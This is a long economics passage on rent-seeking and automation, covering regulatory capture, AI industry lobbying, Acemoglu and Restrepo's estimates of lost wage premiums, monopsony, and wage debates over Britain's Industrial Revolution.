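In the earlier patent example, extending the patent on an existing design from five years to twelve brings its owner another 17,500, so the owner might spend up to that much to get the extension. The extension costs buyers 26,250, of which 8,750 is deadweight loss. If lobbying used up the owner's whole gain, society would lose the full 26,250.

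Licences can protect owners for much longer than patents. From 1938 the US government decided which airlines could fly between states and what fares they could charge, and in forty years it admitted no new major carrier. Posner averaged several studies and found that regulation had raised fares by 66%. Passengers paid $166 for a flight that would have cost $100 under competition, and the extra $66 was about 40% of the airlines' revenue. If demand followed a straight line and the fare was the most profitable one, the deadweight loss was another 20% of revenue. Posner's draft gives the total cost as 20%, but by its own definitions the extra fares and the deadweight loss add up to 60%.

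The airlines could not compete on price, so they competed on service, which raised their costs until they earned only a normal return. Passengers benefited somewhat from the better service, so part of the 60% was not wasted, but they would have preferred the lower fare. Congress voted in 1978 to phase out the controls.

A city that licensed a fixed number of robotaxis and set their fares could repeat this. Posner suggested auctioning such licences, using television channels as his example. Firms would then pay the public the money they would otherwise have spent on lawyers and hearings, so their spending becomes a transfer. But an auction doesn't help passengers if the city issues too few licences.

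### Workers and firms that want to keep machines out

People whose income depends on the old method have as much reason to spend money protecting their position as the owners of the new one. In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers at ports from Maine to Texas went on strike for three days. They won a 62% pay rise over six years, raising their top basic rate from $39 to $63 an hour. The contract they ratified in February 2025 bans fully automated equipment until 2030. Ports can add semi-automated cranes but must hire another worker for each one.

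Suppose one person could supervise four such cranes from a control room. The rule still requires four people. At $63 an hour for 2,000 hours a year, the three extra workers cost $378,000 a year before benefits, which reduces the savings that would have paid for the cranes. Shippers and their customers bear part of the cost.

The strike itself was also expensive, and most of the people who paid for it had no part in the dispute. The strikers gave up about $42 million in basic pay, assuming each lost 24 hours at $39 an hour. JPMorgan analysts estimated that the strike cost the economy $3.8 billion to $4.5 billion a day, though much of that trade was delayed rather than lost.

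West Coast dockworkers had settled the same question differently in 1960. Their union gave up work rules that slowed mechanization, and in return employers paid about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. This had the same advantage as Posner's auction, since the employers' money went to the workers instead of being spent on a long fight.

Drivers have mostly sought protection through legislatures. The Teamsters union backed California bills that would have required a trained person in heavy self-driving trucks, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, Boston councillors proposed requiring a human safety operator in every driverless vehicle. Such a rule removes most of the reason for making a vehicle driverless, so it protects drivers almost as well as a ban. In February 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, withdrew a plan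 to allow commercial robotaxis outside New York City.

Supporters of these rules say they are about safety, and in some cases they may be right. One test is whether the rule would lapse if the vehicles proved safer than human drivers. Such a condition would defeat the purpose of a rule meant to protect jobs, but not of one meant to protect safety.

### What AI companies spend on politics

AI developers spend little on lobbying compared with what the contest model predicts. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million of federal lobbying in 2025, and Meta, which also lobbies on many other issues, reported about $26 million.

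Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in January 2026 that it had raised $125 million. Meta set aside about $65 million for state races. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for stronger AI safety rules. Together, these early commitments total $210 million, a little over 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

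Leading the Future wants light national rules in place of differing state laws. Such rules would help most AI companies, including newcomers, but would not by themselves give any company a monopoly. Anthropic's side wants rules that would bind Anthropic too. In Tullock's terms, both sides' spending is contest spending to the extent that it cancels out, whatever the merits of either cause.

### Two readings of calls for regulation

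In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most powerful AI models. Critics saw this as an attempt to shut out rivals, because a licence costs a small company roughly as much as a large one. If complying cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $68 billion would spend less than 0.02% of it on compliance, while a start-up with annual revenue of $20 million would spend half. But Altman may have been worried about the risks, as he said, and dangerous products often need licences.

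Both motives can be present at once. The economist Bruce Yandle called this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after the two groups that supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, one for profit and the other on principle.

A company's later actions are some evidence of its motive. In May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous. This fits poorly with both the self-interested and the safety explanations of his 2023 position, because by then OpenAI had more rivals to shut out and its models were more capable and so presumably more dangerous. He may have adjusted to a government that was less interested in regulation.

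A rule's design is better evidence of whether it would keep out competitors. In September 2025, Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which requires developers of the largest models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its fuller duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. Most start-ups are exempt, so the law would do little to keep them out. That October, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, nonetheless accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators.

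That charge would be stronger if a company supported rules that its own products already met and its competitors' did not, or a ban on open-weight models where a narrower rule would deal with the same danger. It would be weaker if the company kept supporting the rules after falling behind. Lost revenue and independent confirmation of the danger would also weaken it, as they do when a company holds back a model. Even a sincere company can propose a rule that harms competition, so regulators have to examine the effect on newcomers whatever they conclude about the motive.

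### Could AI wealth capture the state?

The largest prize would be influence over the government. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how a few AI companies could gain this influence without anyone planning it. Governments that fear falling behind China exempt the companies from rules on land, energy and data, give them money and security, and limit competition among them. The companies use these advantages to buy up suppliers and customers. They then spend their profits on lobbying, patronage and persuasion, which brings them more favours.

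Carvalho argues that if AI displaces many workers, income tax revenue will fall just as more people need support. The state would then have to strike a deal with AI companies to tax them, and the companies would gain a say in how the state spends the money. They could also punish opponents by cutting off their access to AI or quietly giving them a worse version. The Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* raises a related concern that AI agents could concentrate market and political power in a few companies.

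Concentrated wealth would also weaken the restraints that Tullock identified. A single owner cannot rely on other owners to pay, so free-riding would no longer limit the owner's spending, while the public would remain as scattered as before. Voters' ability to punish favours would then matter more, but Carvalho expects AI to weaken that too, through surveillance and distraction. He also argues that elites once accepted democracy and public education partly because they needed workers and feared revolt. If machines did the work, elites would have less reason to accept either, even if the AI industry were competitive.

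Carvalho calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome, and says cheap AI would make it less likely. If small organisations could run highly capable models on their own computers, nobody could coerce them by withholding access. He thinks companies that build popular applications might still become very powerful, and that a government could create a monopoly by restricting cheap models on security grounds.

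Evidence on money and votes also counts against easy capture, though it comes from companies far smaller than the ones he imagines. AI companies have not always got their way. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which several large technology companies had supported. That December, President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, which gave the industry part of what Congress had refused.

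The state and the companies also depend on each other. The companies need land, electricity and permits for their data centres, and a government that relied on a few companies for its revenue would have strong reasons to make them pay. It could also take control of them, which would end private capture but might give an authoritarian government the power Carvalho fears. For now, AI money funds opposing campaigns, and each side has an interest in exposing favours the other receives. That check would weaken if the companies merged or began to want the same thing.

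## Automation that removes workers' wage premiums

The dockworkers who struck in 2024 were protecting their pay as well as their jobs. If someone who earns $63 an hour on the docks could earn only $35 elsewhere, the other $28 is worker rent, the part of a wage above what the worker could earn in another job. An employer who replaces that person with a machine no longer has to pay the $28. The employer gains if the machine costs less than the wage, even without a monopoly.

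### Where worker rents come from

Workers earn rents when something keeps their wage above the level at which the firm could fill the job. A union contract can do this, as can a licensing rule that limits who may do the work. Not all high pay is rent. A hospital pays a surgeon well because other hospitals would, and a firm may pay extra for night shifts because few people want them.

Firms also pay rents by choice, to keep staff or to get them to work. Suppose a worker could earn 20 elsewhere. At this job, they could slack off and make 5 on the side, with a 50% chance that the boss notices and fires them. At a wage of 25, a slacker ends up with 30 half the time and 20 the other half. That averages 25, the same as working honestly, so 25 is the lowest wage that keeps the worker from slacking. Economists call this an efficiency wage.

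Workers can also win a share of the profits by bargaining. If a worker brings in 30 and could earn 20 elsewhere, and the worker and employer can't easily replace each other, they may split the difference and again settle on a wage of 25.

### Why machines go to the well-paid tasks first

Suppose a machine can do the job for 22. The firm installs it and gains 3. The worker moves to a job that pays 20 and loses 5. Society loses 2, because it spends 22 on a machine to free a worker whose labour is worth 20 elsewhere. If the machine cost 15, the worker would still lose 5, but the firm would gain 10 and society would gain 5. Automation is wasteful when the machine costs more than the worker could earn elsewhere but less than the firm has to pay the worker.

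If another task pays 20 with no rent, and an equally good machine for it also costs 22, the firm leaves that task to people. Automation is profitable only in the first task, where it removes a rent.

Of the 5 the worker loses, 3 goes to the owner and 2 is spent on the machine. If competitors buy the same machine, they will push down the price of the product, and buyers will gain the 3 instead. The product is then cheaper even though the economy as a whole is poorer.

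Automation that removes wage premiums can make an economy less efficient, even though ending a monopoly profit usually makes it more efficient. A firm that has to pay a wage of 25 stops hiring when another worker would add less than 25, even though the same person would add only 20 elsewhere. So too few people already work in the well-paid jobs, and automation moves more of them out.

The worker could offer to stay for 22. The firm would do as well as with the machine, the worker would lose 3 instead of 5, and nobody would waste anything. The argument therefore depends on wages not falling enough. A national union contract may rule out a local pay cut, and if a firm pays 25 to prevent slacking, its workers would slack at 22.

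### What happened in the United States, 1980 to 2016

The main evidence that firms automate this way comes from *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025), published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in May 2026. Rent dissipation here means the loss of worker rents when firms automate well-paid tasks, although economists also use the term for spending to compete for rents. The study divides American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the United States, and compares each group's wages in 1980 and around 2016.

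To estimate how much of its work each group lost to machines, Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated how much of the fall in labour share in each of 49 industries was associated with the industry's use of robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery. They then assigned the losses to the groups that did the industry's routine work in 1980. For example, if a group had 40% of its jobs in an industry where automation cut the labour share by 20%, and its members were one and a half times as likely as the industry's other workers to do routine tasks, the group lost about 12% of its tasks (0.4 × 1.5 × 20%), or roughly 10% after the study's adjustments. Workers in the middle and lower middle of the pay scale lost 15% to 20% of their tasks, while people with postgraduate degrees lost few.

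Groups that lost 10 percentage points more of their tasks saw their average wage fall about 20% relative to other groups. Most of that decline would happen even without rents, because machines reduce demand for those workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo separated out the effect of rents in two ways.

One way to detect lost wage premiums is to compare wage losses within each group of workers. The lowest-paid members of a group probably earn no premium, so their pay falls only because demand for their work does. Higher-paid members can also lose a job that paid a premium. For every 10 percentage points of a group's tasks lost to automation, wages fell by about 16% in the bottom two fifths of the group, but by 25% to 30% between the 70th and 90th percentiles. At the very top, the fall was about as small as at the bottom, perhaps because machines could not yet do some of the best-paid work. After controlling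 for education, sex and industry, the extra loss above the 30th percentile averaged 3.7% for each 10% of tasks automated. This implies that the automated tasks had paid about 37% more than the group's average job.

The other way was to measure rents directly and see whether exposed groups moved out of the jobs that paid them. The study used four signs of a rent:

| Sign that a job pays a rent | Implied premium in the automated tasks |
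|---|---|
| Similar workers earned more in that industry and occupation in 1980 | 39% |
| Workers who lost such a job took a large pay cut in the next one | 20% |
| Few workers left for another employer | 28% |
| Few workers quit into unemployment | 45% |

Acemoglu and Restrepo settled on 35% and put it into a model of the whole economy, in which displaced workers compete with other groups for the remaining tasks. By this estimate, automation explains 52% of the rise in wage inequality between groups from 1980 to 2016, and lost rents account for 10 of those 52 percentage points. Automation lowered the pay of men without a college degree by 8%, of which 5.6 points came from lost rents.

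The results for productivity, meaning the output from a given amount of labour and capital, are more striking. They also depend heavily on the size of the premium:

| Premium in automated tasks | Productivity gain from cheaper production | Productivity lost through rent dissipation | Net change in productivity | Net change in average wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.0% | 1.7% | +1.3% | +1.9% |
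| 35% | 3.0% | 2.7% | +0.3% | +0.5% |
| 50% | 3.0% | 3.5% | −0.5% | −0.7% |

The study's main finding, that rent dissipation offset 60% to 90% of the productivity gains from automation, comes from the first two rows. US productivity rose by about a third over the period, so on these figures almost none of the rise came from automation. In *Study*, an MIT News article, Dizikes (2026) quotes Acemoglu summarizing the result as "You can reduce costs while reducing productivity."

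### How far to trust the estimates

The premium might not be a rent. If the lost jobs paid more because they were dirty or dangerous, a worker who moves to a safer job at lower pay is no worse off, and automating the job was sensible. Acemoglu and Restrepo adjusted wages for working conditions using a 1977 survey, which lowered the 37% estimate to 28%. But the survey is old, and they averaged its answers by industry, so the adjustment misses differences between jobs in the same factory. The evidence on quitting is more convincing, because workers wouldn't be especially reluctant to leave a job whose higher pay only made up for its unpleasantness.

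Skill is harder to rule out as an explanation for the higher wages. The figures on pay cuts after job loss follow the same person from one job to the next, so the cuts don't just reflect better workers having better jobs. But they could reflect skills that are valuable in only one industry. An experienced typesetter would seldom quit and would take a large pay cut after losing the job, even if the old wage only matched the value of the skill. The true premium may therefore be nearer the bottom of the range, where automation still produces a modest gain.

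American workers after 1980 also faced growing imports, shrinking unions and a minimum wage that lost value. The pattern within groups remains after controlling for the minimum wage and the share of each group's members who worked in manufacturing. Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2022 paper on the same groups found that the link between lost tasks and lower wages held after they controlled for union decline and changes in firms' market power. The evidence for the direction of the effect is stronger than the evidence for its size. Restrepo's own survey of the research reports wide support for the idea that automation displaces workers, but in qualitative terms. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate of automation's share of the rise in inequality has also changed, from 60% in their slides for a July 2023 conference to 52%.

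Earlier studies found a similar role for lost rents. Bound and Johnson attributed 10% to 20% of the change in wages between groups from 1979 to 1988 to lost rents from all causes. Borjas and Ramey found that lost rents accounted for 15% to 33% of the effect of trade on the pay gap between college graduates and others.

Studies of individual firms show less harm to workers. *Artificial Intelligence and Market Power* (2025) cites Aghion and colleagues, who found that automation raised firms' employment and sales without significantly affecting wages inside them. This conflicts less than it seems to with the loss of wage premiums, because workers who leave an automating firm for worse jobs drop out of that firm's wage figures. The same paper cites de Souza and Li, who found that robots cut the employment and pay of low-skilled workers but that machines designed to assist these workers raised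 both by about as much.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the fall in the labour share contributed about 16% of US wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because the extra output more than made up for workers' smaller share of it. Their calculation assumes competitive markets, and they say the result would not hold if the share fell because of rent extraction. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation also raises the average wage, by 4.5%, but lost rents offset about 4 points of that gain. The main disagreement between the two papers is whether the displaced workers had been earning rents.

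The productivity figure is the least certain of the main results. It assumes that every kind of automation cut the cost of a task by 30%, an estimate that comes from industrial robots in manufacturing. If office software saved much more, the gains were larger. If the average saving had been twice as big and all else the same, lost rents would have offset a little under half of the gains, not 90%. The estimate of automation's share of inequality is more robust and stays between 51% and 53% whichever of the three premiums goes into the model.

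Acemoglu and Restrepo also find suggestive evidence that rent dissipation was stronger early in the period. This would make sense if firms automated the tasks with the largest rents first. Later automation would then remove smaller wage premiums, and more of the cost savings would be real savings in resources.

### Employers that hold pay down

A firm can also have too much incentive to automate even when its workers earn no wage premium. An employer with few rivals for staff can pay workers less than they add to its revenue, because many would find it hard to leave. Economists call this monopsony, a buyer's version of monopoly.

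Suppose a factory is the main employer in a small town. It has ten workers at 20 each, and to keep nine it would have to pay only 19. Losing one worker cuts the wage bill from 200 to 171, a saving of 29. A machine that replaces that worker for 25 is therefore profitable, although the worker cost only 20. The factory gains 4 and the nine who stay lose 1 each. If the worker who left can earn 20 elsewhere, society is 5 worse off. In general, the last worker costs such an employer

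w × (1 + 1/θ)

where w is the wage and θ is the percentage of staff the firm would lose if it cut pay by 1%. Here θ is about 2, so the last worker costs about 30. In a competitive labour market θ is very large, and the last worker costs only the wage.

Azar, Chugunova and colleagues (2023), in *Monopsony and Automation*, studied the effect of robots on 722 local labour markets in the United States from 1990 to 2015. On average, one more robot per thousand workers reduced private employment by about 2%. The effect on employment was about 60% larger, and the effect on hourly wages 35% larger, in areas at the 75th percentile of employer concentration than in areas at the 25th. The researchers had no data on which areas bought robots, so they inferred exposure from each area's industries and the spread of robots in Europe. Their theory also allows for larger job losses in competitive labour markets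 if firms everywhere have already automated all they can.

A minimum wage can discourage automation in one situation and encourage it in the other. If the law requires the factory to pay 20 however many people it employs, replacing one worker saves only 20, and the machine, which costs 25, is no longer worth using. Where workers already earn rents, raising their pay further makes a machine more attractive. A government would need to know which situation it faced, and both may exist in the same town.

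Breaking up large employers would only partly help. Naidu and Posner (2021), in *Labor Monopsony and the Limits of the Law*, argue that much of employers' power exists even where many firms are hiring and new ones can enter freely. They conclude that competition law needs to be combined with other labour market rules.

Automation may in turn strengthen employers' bargaining position. In the earlier bargain, the firm and the worker settled on 25. Once a machine is available for 22, the firm can refuse to pay more than that, and a worker with no better option will accept. The owner gains the same 3 without buying the machine. Workers can therefore lose pay even where firms never install the machines.

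Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, estimated that the average German manufacturing plant paid workers 79 cents for each extra euro they brought in. Employers gained power over routine workers where local industries were more exposed to robots, but only in parts of East Germany where unions were weak. Kirov and Traina found that US factories that invested more in computing had more power over pay, while Mengano found that such investment mattered little in France.

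Germany is one of the heaviest users of industrial robots, yet employers' power over pay in its manufacturing sector as a whole fell between 1997 and 2018, because other forces outweighed any effect of the robots. The fall was sharpest after 2009, when the lowest wages rose.

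## Who gained from mechanisation, 1780 to 1914

The handloom weavers of north-west England lost a wage premium more than 150 years before the American workers whom Acemoglu and Restrepo studied. Spinning machines made cotton yarn cheap from the 1770s, but weavers still wove it by hand, mostly at home, so manufacturers needed many more of them. Their number in Britain rose from about 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. In *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2017), the economic historian Robert Allen estimated that between 1793 and 1817 they earned 93% more, on average, than they would have if their pay had kept its old ratio to a building labourer's.

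Handloom weavers' average weekly earnings fell from 240 old pence (£1) in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830, according to Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024). Workers in cotton factories earned about 120 pence in both 1806 and 1820. Parliament estimated that a weaver's weekly income bought about 281 pounds of basic food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820. The weavers were petitioning for help and had reason to exaggerate, but several independent sources show the same fall.

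### Why the power loom arrived, and what it did

High pay made it worth replacing weavers with a poor machine. William Horrocks's power loom of 1802 averaged 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, about half the speed of a good hand weaver. By Allen's calculation, that was just fast enough to undercut hand-woven cloth, which cost 300 pence a piece, once mills also had a new machine for preparing the yarn. If weavers had earned no premium, hand-woven cloth would have cost 245 pence, and a power loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute to compete, a speed inventors reached only around 1820. Irish linen supports the argument. With minor changes, power looms could weave linen, but manufacturers in Ulster kept using handlooms until the famine of the 1840s cut the number of workers and wages rose.

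The power loom explains only part of the collapse in handloom weavers' pay. About 85% of the fall between 1806 and 1830 had happened by 1820, when power looms wove only a tenth of Britain's cotton cloth. Harley, in *Prices and Profits in Cotton Textiles During the Industrial Revolution*, attributes the early decline to the many workers who moved into weaving for its high pay, and to wars that cut exports. Because piece rates could fall freely, most weavers stayed in the trade and earned less. Power looms then prevented a recovery in pay. They wove 55% of the cloth by 1832 and 95% by 1845, and by 1860 only about 10,000 handloom weavers remained.

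### Where the savings went

The table breaks down the price of a standard piece of printing cloth, using Harley's figures in shillings, adjusted for the cost of living. The weaving column covers the weaver's pay and the manufacturer's costs and profit.

| Years | Price of cloth | Raw cotton | Spinning | Weaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1782–85 | 49.0 | 11.4 | 31.5 | 6.1 |
| 1796–1800 | 30.9 | 11.8 | 8.2 | 10.9 |
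| 1811–15 | 19.5 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 10.1 |
| 1826–30 | 9.8 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

Cloth became 80% cheaper in about 45 years. Cheaper spinning accounts for three quarters of the fall in price, and cheaper raw cotton for most of the rest. Buyers therefore gained mainly from spinning machines, although cheaper weaving accounts for about 30% of the fall after the late 1790s.

Richard Arkwright held a patent monopoly on his water-powered spinning machine from 1769 and made large profits for more than a decade. Rivals were already copying him when his patent protection lapsed in the early 1780s, and yarn prices then dropped quickly. In 1787 the industry unsuccessfully asked the government to protect it from cheaper Indian cloth.

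Harley used surviving account books to estimate what cotton firms earned after that. One weaving business made about 11% a year on its capital between 1777 and 1809, after allowing for the partners' own work. Samuel Greg's spinning mill made 10% to 13% between 1797 and 1815, and a third firm lost money on average between 1801 and 1810. Lenders to such firms typically received 5%, so these returns were modest for a risky trade. Three firms are a small sample, but all three eventually prospered while many others failed, so the typical return was probably lower. Competition had passed most of the savings to buyers, many of them abroad. By 1814–16 cotton goods made up 42% of British exports.

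### Ricardo changes his mind

Until about 1820, David Ricardo thought that mechanisation benefited everyone. An inventor would make high profits until competitors pushed the price down to cost, and workers could then buy more with the same wages. Anyone who lost a job would find another, because the capital that had paid them still existed. In the 1821 edition of his *Principles*, Ricardo added a chapter, "On Machinery", in which he withdrew his claim about workers.

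David Ricardo imagines an owner with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays a year's wages. The workers produce goods worth £15,000, which covers the wages and leaves a profit of £2,000, or 10% of the whole capital. One year the owner sets half the workers to building a machine, and ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. He takes his usual £2,000, which leaves £5,500 for the next year's wages instead of £13,000. From then on the business needs to produce only £7,500 of goods a year to cover those wages and the same profit.

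In Ricardo's example, the owner's money profit stays the same but buys more, because the machine has made goods cheaper. More than half the workers lose their jobs. Ricardo concluded that workers were right to think machinery often hurt them. His argument doesn't depend on monopoly, since the owner earns an ordinary 10%. Workers lose because the owner has spent wage money on a machine, and nobody else yet has the capital to employ them.

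Ricardo expected workers' losses from machinery to shrink. Cheaper goods would let owners save more from the same income, and those savings would employ people again. Owners might also spend their gains on servants. He admitted that he had assumed a sudden invention to illustrate the principle, whereas real inventions come gradually and mostly absorb new savings. He also opposed discouraging machinery, because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody at home.

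Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably changed his mind, since he entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on its committee on poor relief. He does not give this reason in the chapter.

### The Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) named the period when British wages lagged behind output after Engels. Allen reported that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 and real wages by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

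Nobody at the time recorded the country's total profits, so Allen estimated them by subtracting labour income and farmland rent from national output. For labour income, he raised manual workers' earnings by 14% to allow for salaried and self-employed people, then multiplied average earnings by the number of workers. For rent, he multiplied the rent per acre by the area of farmland. By this method, the labour share fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about half by the middle of the nineteenth, while the profit share rose from 20% to over 40%. The estimated annual return on capital, which is profits divided by the value of the capital stock, rose from about 10% to over 20%.

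Any error in the other figures carries over into the profit figure. If rent took 12% of output and the labour share was really 55% instead of 50%, profit would be 33% of output, not 38%.

### Scarce capital without monopoly

Allen attributes the pause to a shortage of capital under competition. Technical progress sped up after 1800, and the new methods needed mills and machines, while a growing urban population needed houses and docks. Producers could not easily substitute labour for capital. Allen put the elasticity of substitution between the two at about 0.2 for 1810, which means that a 1% fall in capital relative to labour raises the return on capital by about 5% relative to wages. Allen counts a more productive worker as more labour, so faster technical progress makes capital scarcer in the same way as a larger population. When investment did not keep up with technology, firms competed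 for capital, and its owners collected the gain.

The shortage of capital ended because the owners invested part of what they gained. Workers saved almost nothing, while landlords saved about 14% of their income and capitalists about 20%. At these rates, the shift of income towards profits between 1780 and 1840 would have raised investment from about 7.5% of national income to 9.3%. By mid-century capital had caught up with technology, and wages then rose in line with output. When Allen ran his model without population growth, the pause in wage growth almost disappeared, because fewer new workers needed equipping.

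Caselli and Manning show that competition passes the gains from technology to workers if the return on capital stays steady. In Allen's account, the return doubled between 1800 and 1840, so competition passed the gains to owners instead. Their extra income resembled the rent on Ricardo's best farmland, except that people could build more capital. Because this income arose under competition, breaking up firms would not have removed it.

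### What the revisions leave standing

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, corrected Allen's headline figures. According to the same sources, output per worker rose by 39%, not 46%, and real wages rose by 18%, not 12%, when calculated with Allen's own price index.

Other researchers' wage estimates differ much more. Charles Feinstein's 1998 study, the source of the 12%, also adjusted earnings for unemployment, family size and the costs of town life. It concluded that the average working-class family's living standard improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s, according to the abstract in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, who used the pay of workers hired by the year, found that real earnings rose 35% between 1780 and 1840. Gregory Clark found a 46.5% rise, more than the growth in output per worker. Crafts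 and Allen both reject Clark's series, Allen mainly because of its price index.

Crafts's most important correction also concerns prices. To find out what workers could afford, researchers divide money wages by the cost of living. But the labour share depends on wages relative to the price of what the country produces:

labour share = (money wage / price of output) / output per worker

Crafts starts from a labour share of 55.8% in 1800. By 1840, output per worker had risen 26%. Wages had risen 16% relative to the cost of living, which would put the labour share at 51%, but 34% relative to the price of output, which puts it at 59%. The two wage measures diverged because exports such as cotton cloth became very cheap, while workers spent most of their money on other things. Workers kept their share of the value of output, but foreign customers received part of the benefit of cheap cloth.

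Allen had checked his result at current prices and still found that the labour share fell, from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. But for that check he used older estimates of national income than Crafts did. The table compares four sets of estimates, all as Crafts reports them, in percentages of national income.

| Estimate | Labour, 1800 | Labour, 1840 | Labour, 1860 | Profits, 1800 | Profits, 1860 |
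|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen, 2009 | 55.8 | 49.0 | 44.4 | 25.9 | 47.1 |
| Allen, 2019 (for 1798, 1846 and 1867) | 56.6 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 25.4 | 38.6 |
| Clark, 2010 | 57.7 | 64.5 | 65.1 | 24.6 | 27.2 |
| Crafts, 2020 | 55.8 | 59.2 | 60.2 | 25.9 | 31.3 |

Of the four sets of estimates, only Allen's original set shows a large fall in the labour share. His later work, based on contemporary tables of incomes by social class, does not. The profit share rose in all four sets, largely at the expense of landowners, whose rents fell from about 18% of income to between 6% and 9%. Crafts describes this as a transfer from the old rich to the new rich.

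These revisions weaken Allen's explanation as well as his figures, because he derived the low elasticity from the change in shares. In Crafts's estimates, the return on capital rose from about 10% in 1770 to 15% in 1800, then moved between 13% and 17% until 1860. Capital may have been scarce, but by these estimates it did not become much scarcer during the pause. Greg's mill was not short of capital, and often held more cash than its buildings, machinery and stock were worth.

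Crafts thinks there were few gains to share. Output per worker rose only 16% in the fifty years to 1820, and steam power added almost nothing to productivity growth before 1830. Meanwhile, population growth had tripled to more than 1% a year. Judging by earlier centuries, that alone should have cut real wages by about a quarter.

The researchers agree that real wages rose little before the 1810s at the earliest and grew steadily from the mid- or late 1830s. Nobody disputes that the handloom weavers were ruined. ITIF, a think tank that favours faster adoption of AI, argues in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* that the gloomy account is at best contested and at worst wrong. How the labour share changed is indeed contested. But even on the more optimistic estimates, a weaver who was thirty in 1806 had no realistic prospect of earning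 as much again.

### Power, patents and unions

Acemoglu and Johnson, in their article and in their 2023 book *Power and Progress*, accept that machines can reduce the demand for labour but put more weight on who held power. Before 1832 fewer than one in ten British men could vote. The law stopped workers from bargaining together, yet factory owners agreed not to hire people who had quit other employers nearby. In Manchester in 1819, the authorities used force to break up a meeting of perhaps 60,000 people who wanted political reform. Following the historian E. P. Thompson, Acemoglu and Johnson stress that factory workers also lost control over their hours and pace of work.

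Patents are the weakest part of such an account. Arkwright's protection ended in the 1780s and Watt's in 1800, decades before wages caught up.

The ban on unions probably lowered pay, but employers with many competitors could not keep the savings for long, because rivals paying the same low wages would undercut them. Acemoglu and Johnson write that successful entrepreneurs made huge profits, and some did, but the ordinary returns in Harley's account books suggest that low wages mostly made cloth cheaper. The case that unequal power hurt workers is stronger for working conditions, which don't appear in wage statistics. Twelve-hour days and child labour were partly the result of who could vote and strike.

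The clearest artificial scarcity of the period was in food, not machinery. The Corn Laws restricted grain imports until 1846, which kept bread prices and farm rents high. Allen treats the laws as incidental because his model reproduces the later rise in wages without them, but they still reduced what a wage could buy.

### What raised wages later, and whether it could happen again

Between 1860 and 1900 real wages rose by about 1.6% a year, while output per worker rose by 1%. In Allen's figures the labour share returned to its eighteenth-century level by about 1900 and slipped again in the decade before 1914. He attributes the recovery mainly to the build-up of capital, and to a lesser extent to cheap American grain and to emigration, which made workers scarcer.

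Acemoglu and Johnson emphasise new kinds of work. Railways, engineering and large factories needed drivers, mechanics, designers and clerks. This change was already under way in the early 19th century, and lower-middle-class families grew from about 9% of all families in 1798 to 15% in 1846. Acemoglu and Johnson also credit votes and unions, which probably helped to sustain the rise but can't have started it. Wages were growing by the late 1830s, but most urban working men could not vote until 1867 and unions had no secure legal status until 1871.

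In Allen's account, the build-up of capital raised wages because new mills needed people to run them. More investment in AI could do the same for workers whose tasks AI cannot perform. For everyone else, each additional data centre would add competition and push wages down. Today's shortage of chips could therefore end without any rise in wages.

New tasks raised pay because only people could do them. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, which Acemoglu and Johnson helped to found, argues that workers are more likely to share in the gains if companies use AI to create such tasks. Creating them was easier with power looms, which could not learn new work such as keeping accounts. An AI system may learn a new task about as fast as a person can, and employers would then have no reason to pay a person more for it.

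Strikes work only while employers need the strikers. The right to vote doesn't depend on that directly, but if Carvalho is right that elites accepted democracy partly because they needed workers, it may be less secure in an economy that can do without them.

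## Markups, leading firms and the labour share since 1980

Cotton cloth became cheap in the nineteenth century because rival firms copied the machines and undercut one another. Economists disagree about how well competition has lowered prices in this way since 1980, and much of the dispute is about markups, the ratio of price to marginal cost. If automation lowers costs and firms keep more of the saving than they used to, markups will rise. Company accounts report neither prices nor marginal costs, so researchers have to infer markups.

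### Reading a markup from company accounts

The usual method starts with an input that a firm can adjust freely, such as materials. Suppose a company has sales of 100, spends 70 on such inputs, and gets 0.85% more output when it uses 1% more of them. The 0.85 is the input's output elasticity. The additional inputs cost 0.70, so 1% more output costs 0.70/0.85, or about 0.82. That output sells for 1, which makes the markup 1/0.82, or about 1.21. In general,

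markup = output elasticity × sales / spending on the variable input

The method needs no data on prices and no theory of how firms compete, so researchers can apply it to thousands of companies at once. It does assume that firms minimise their costs and cannot influence the price of the input.

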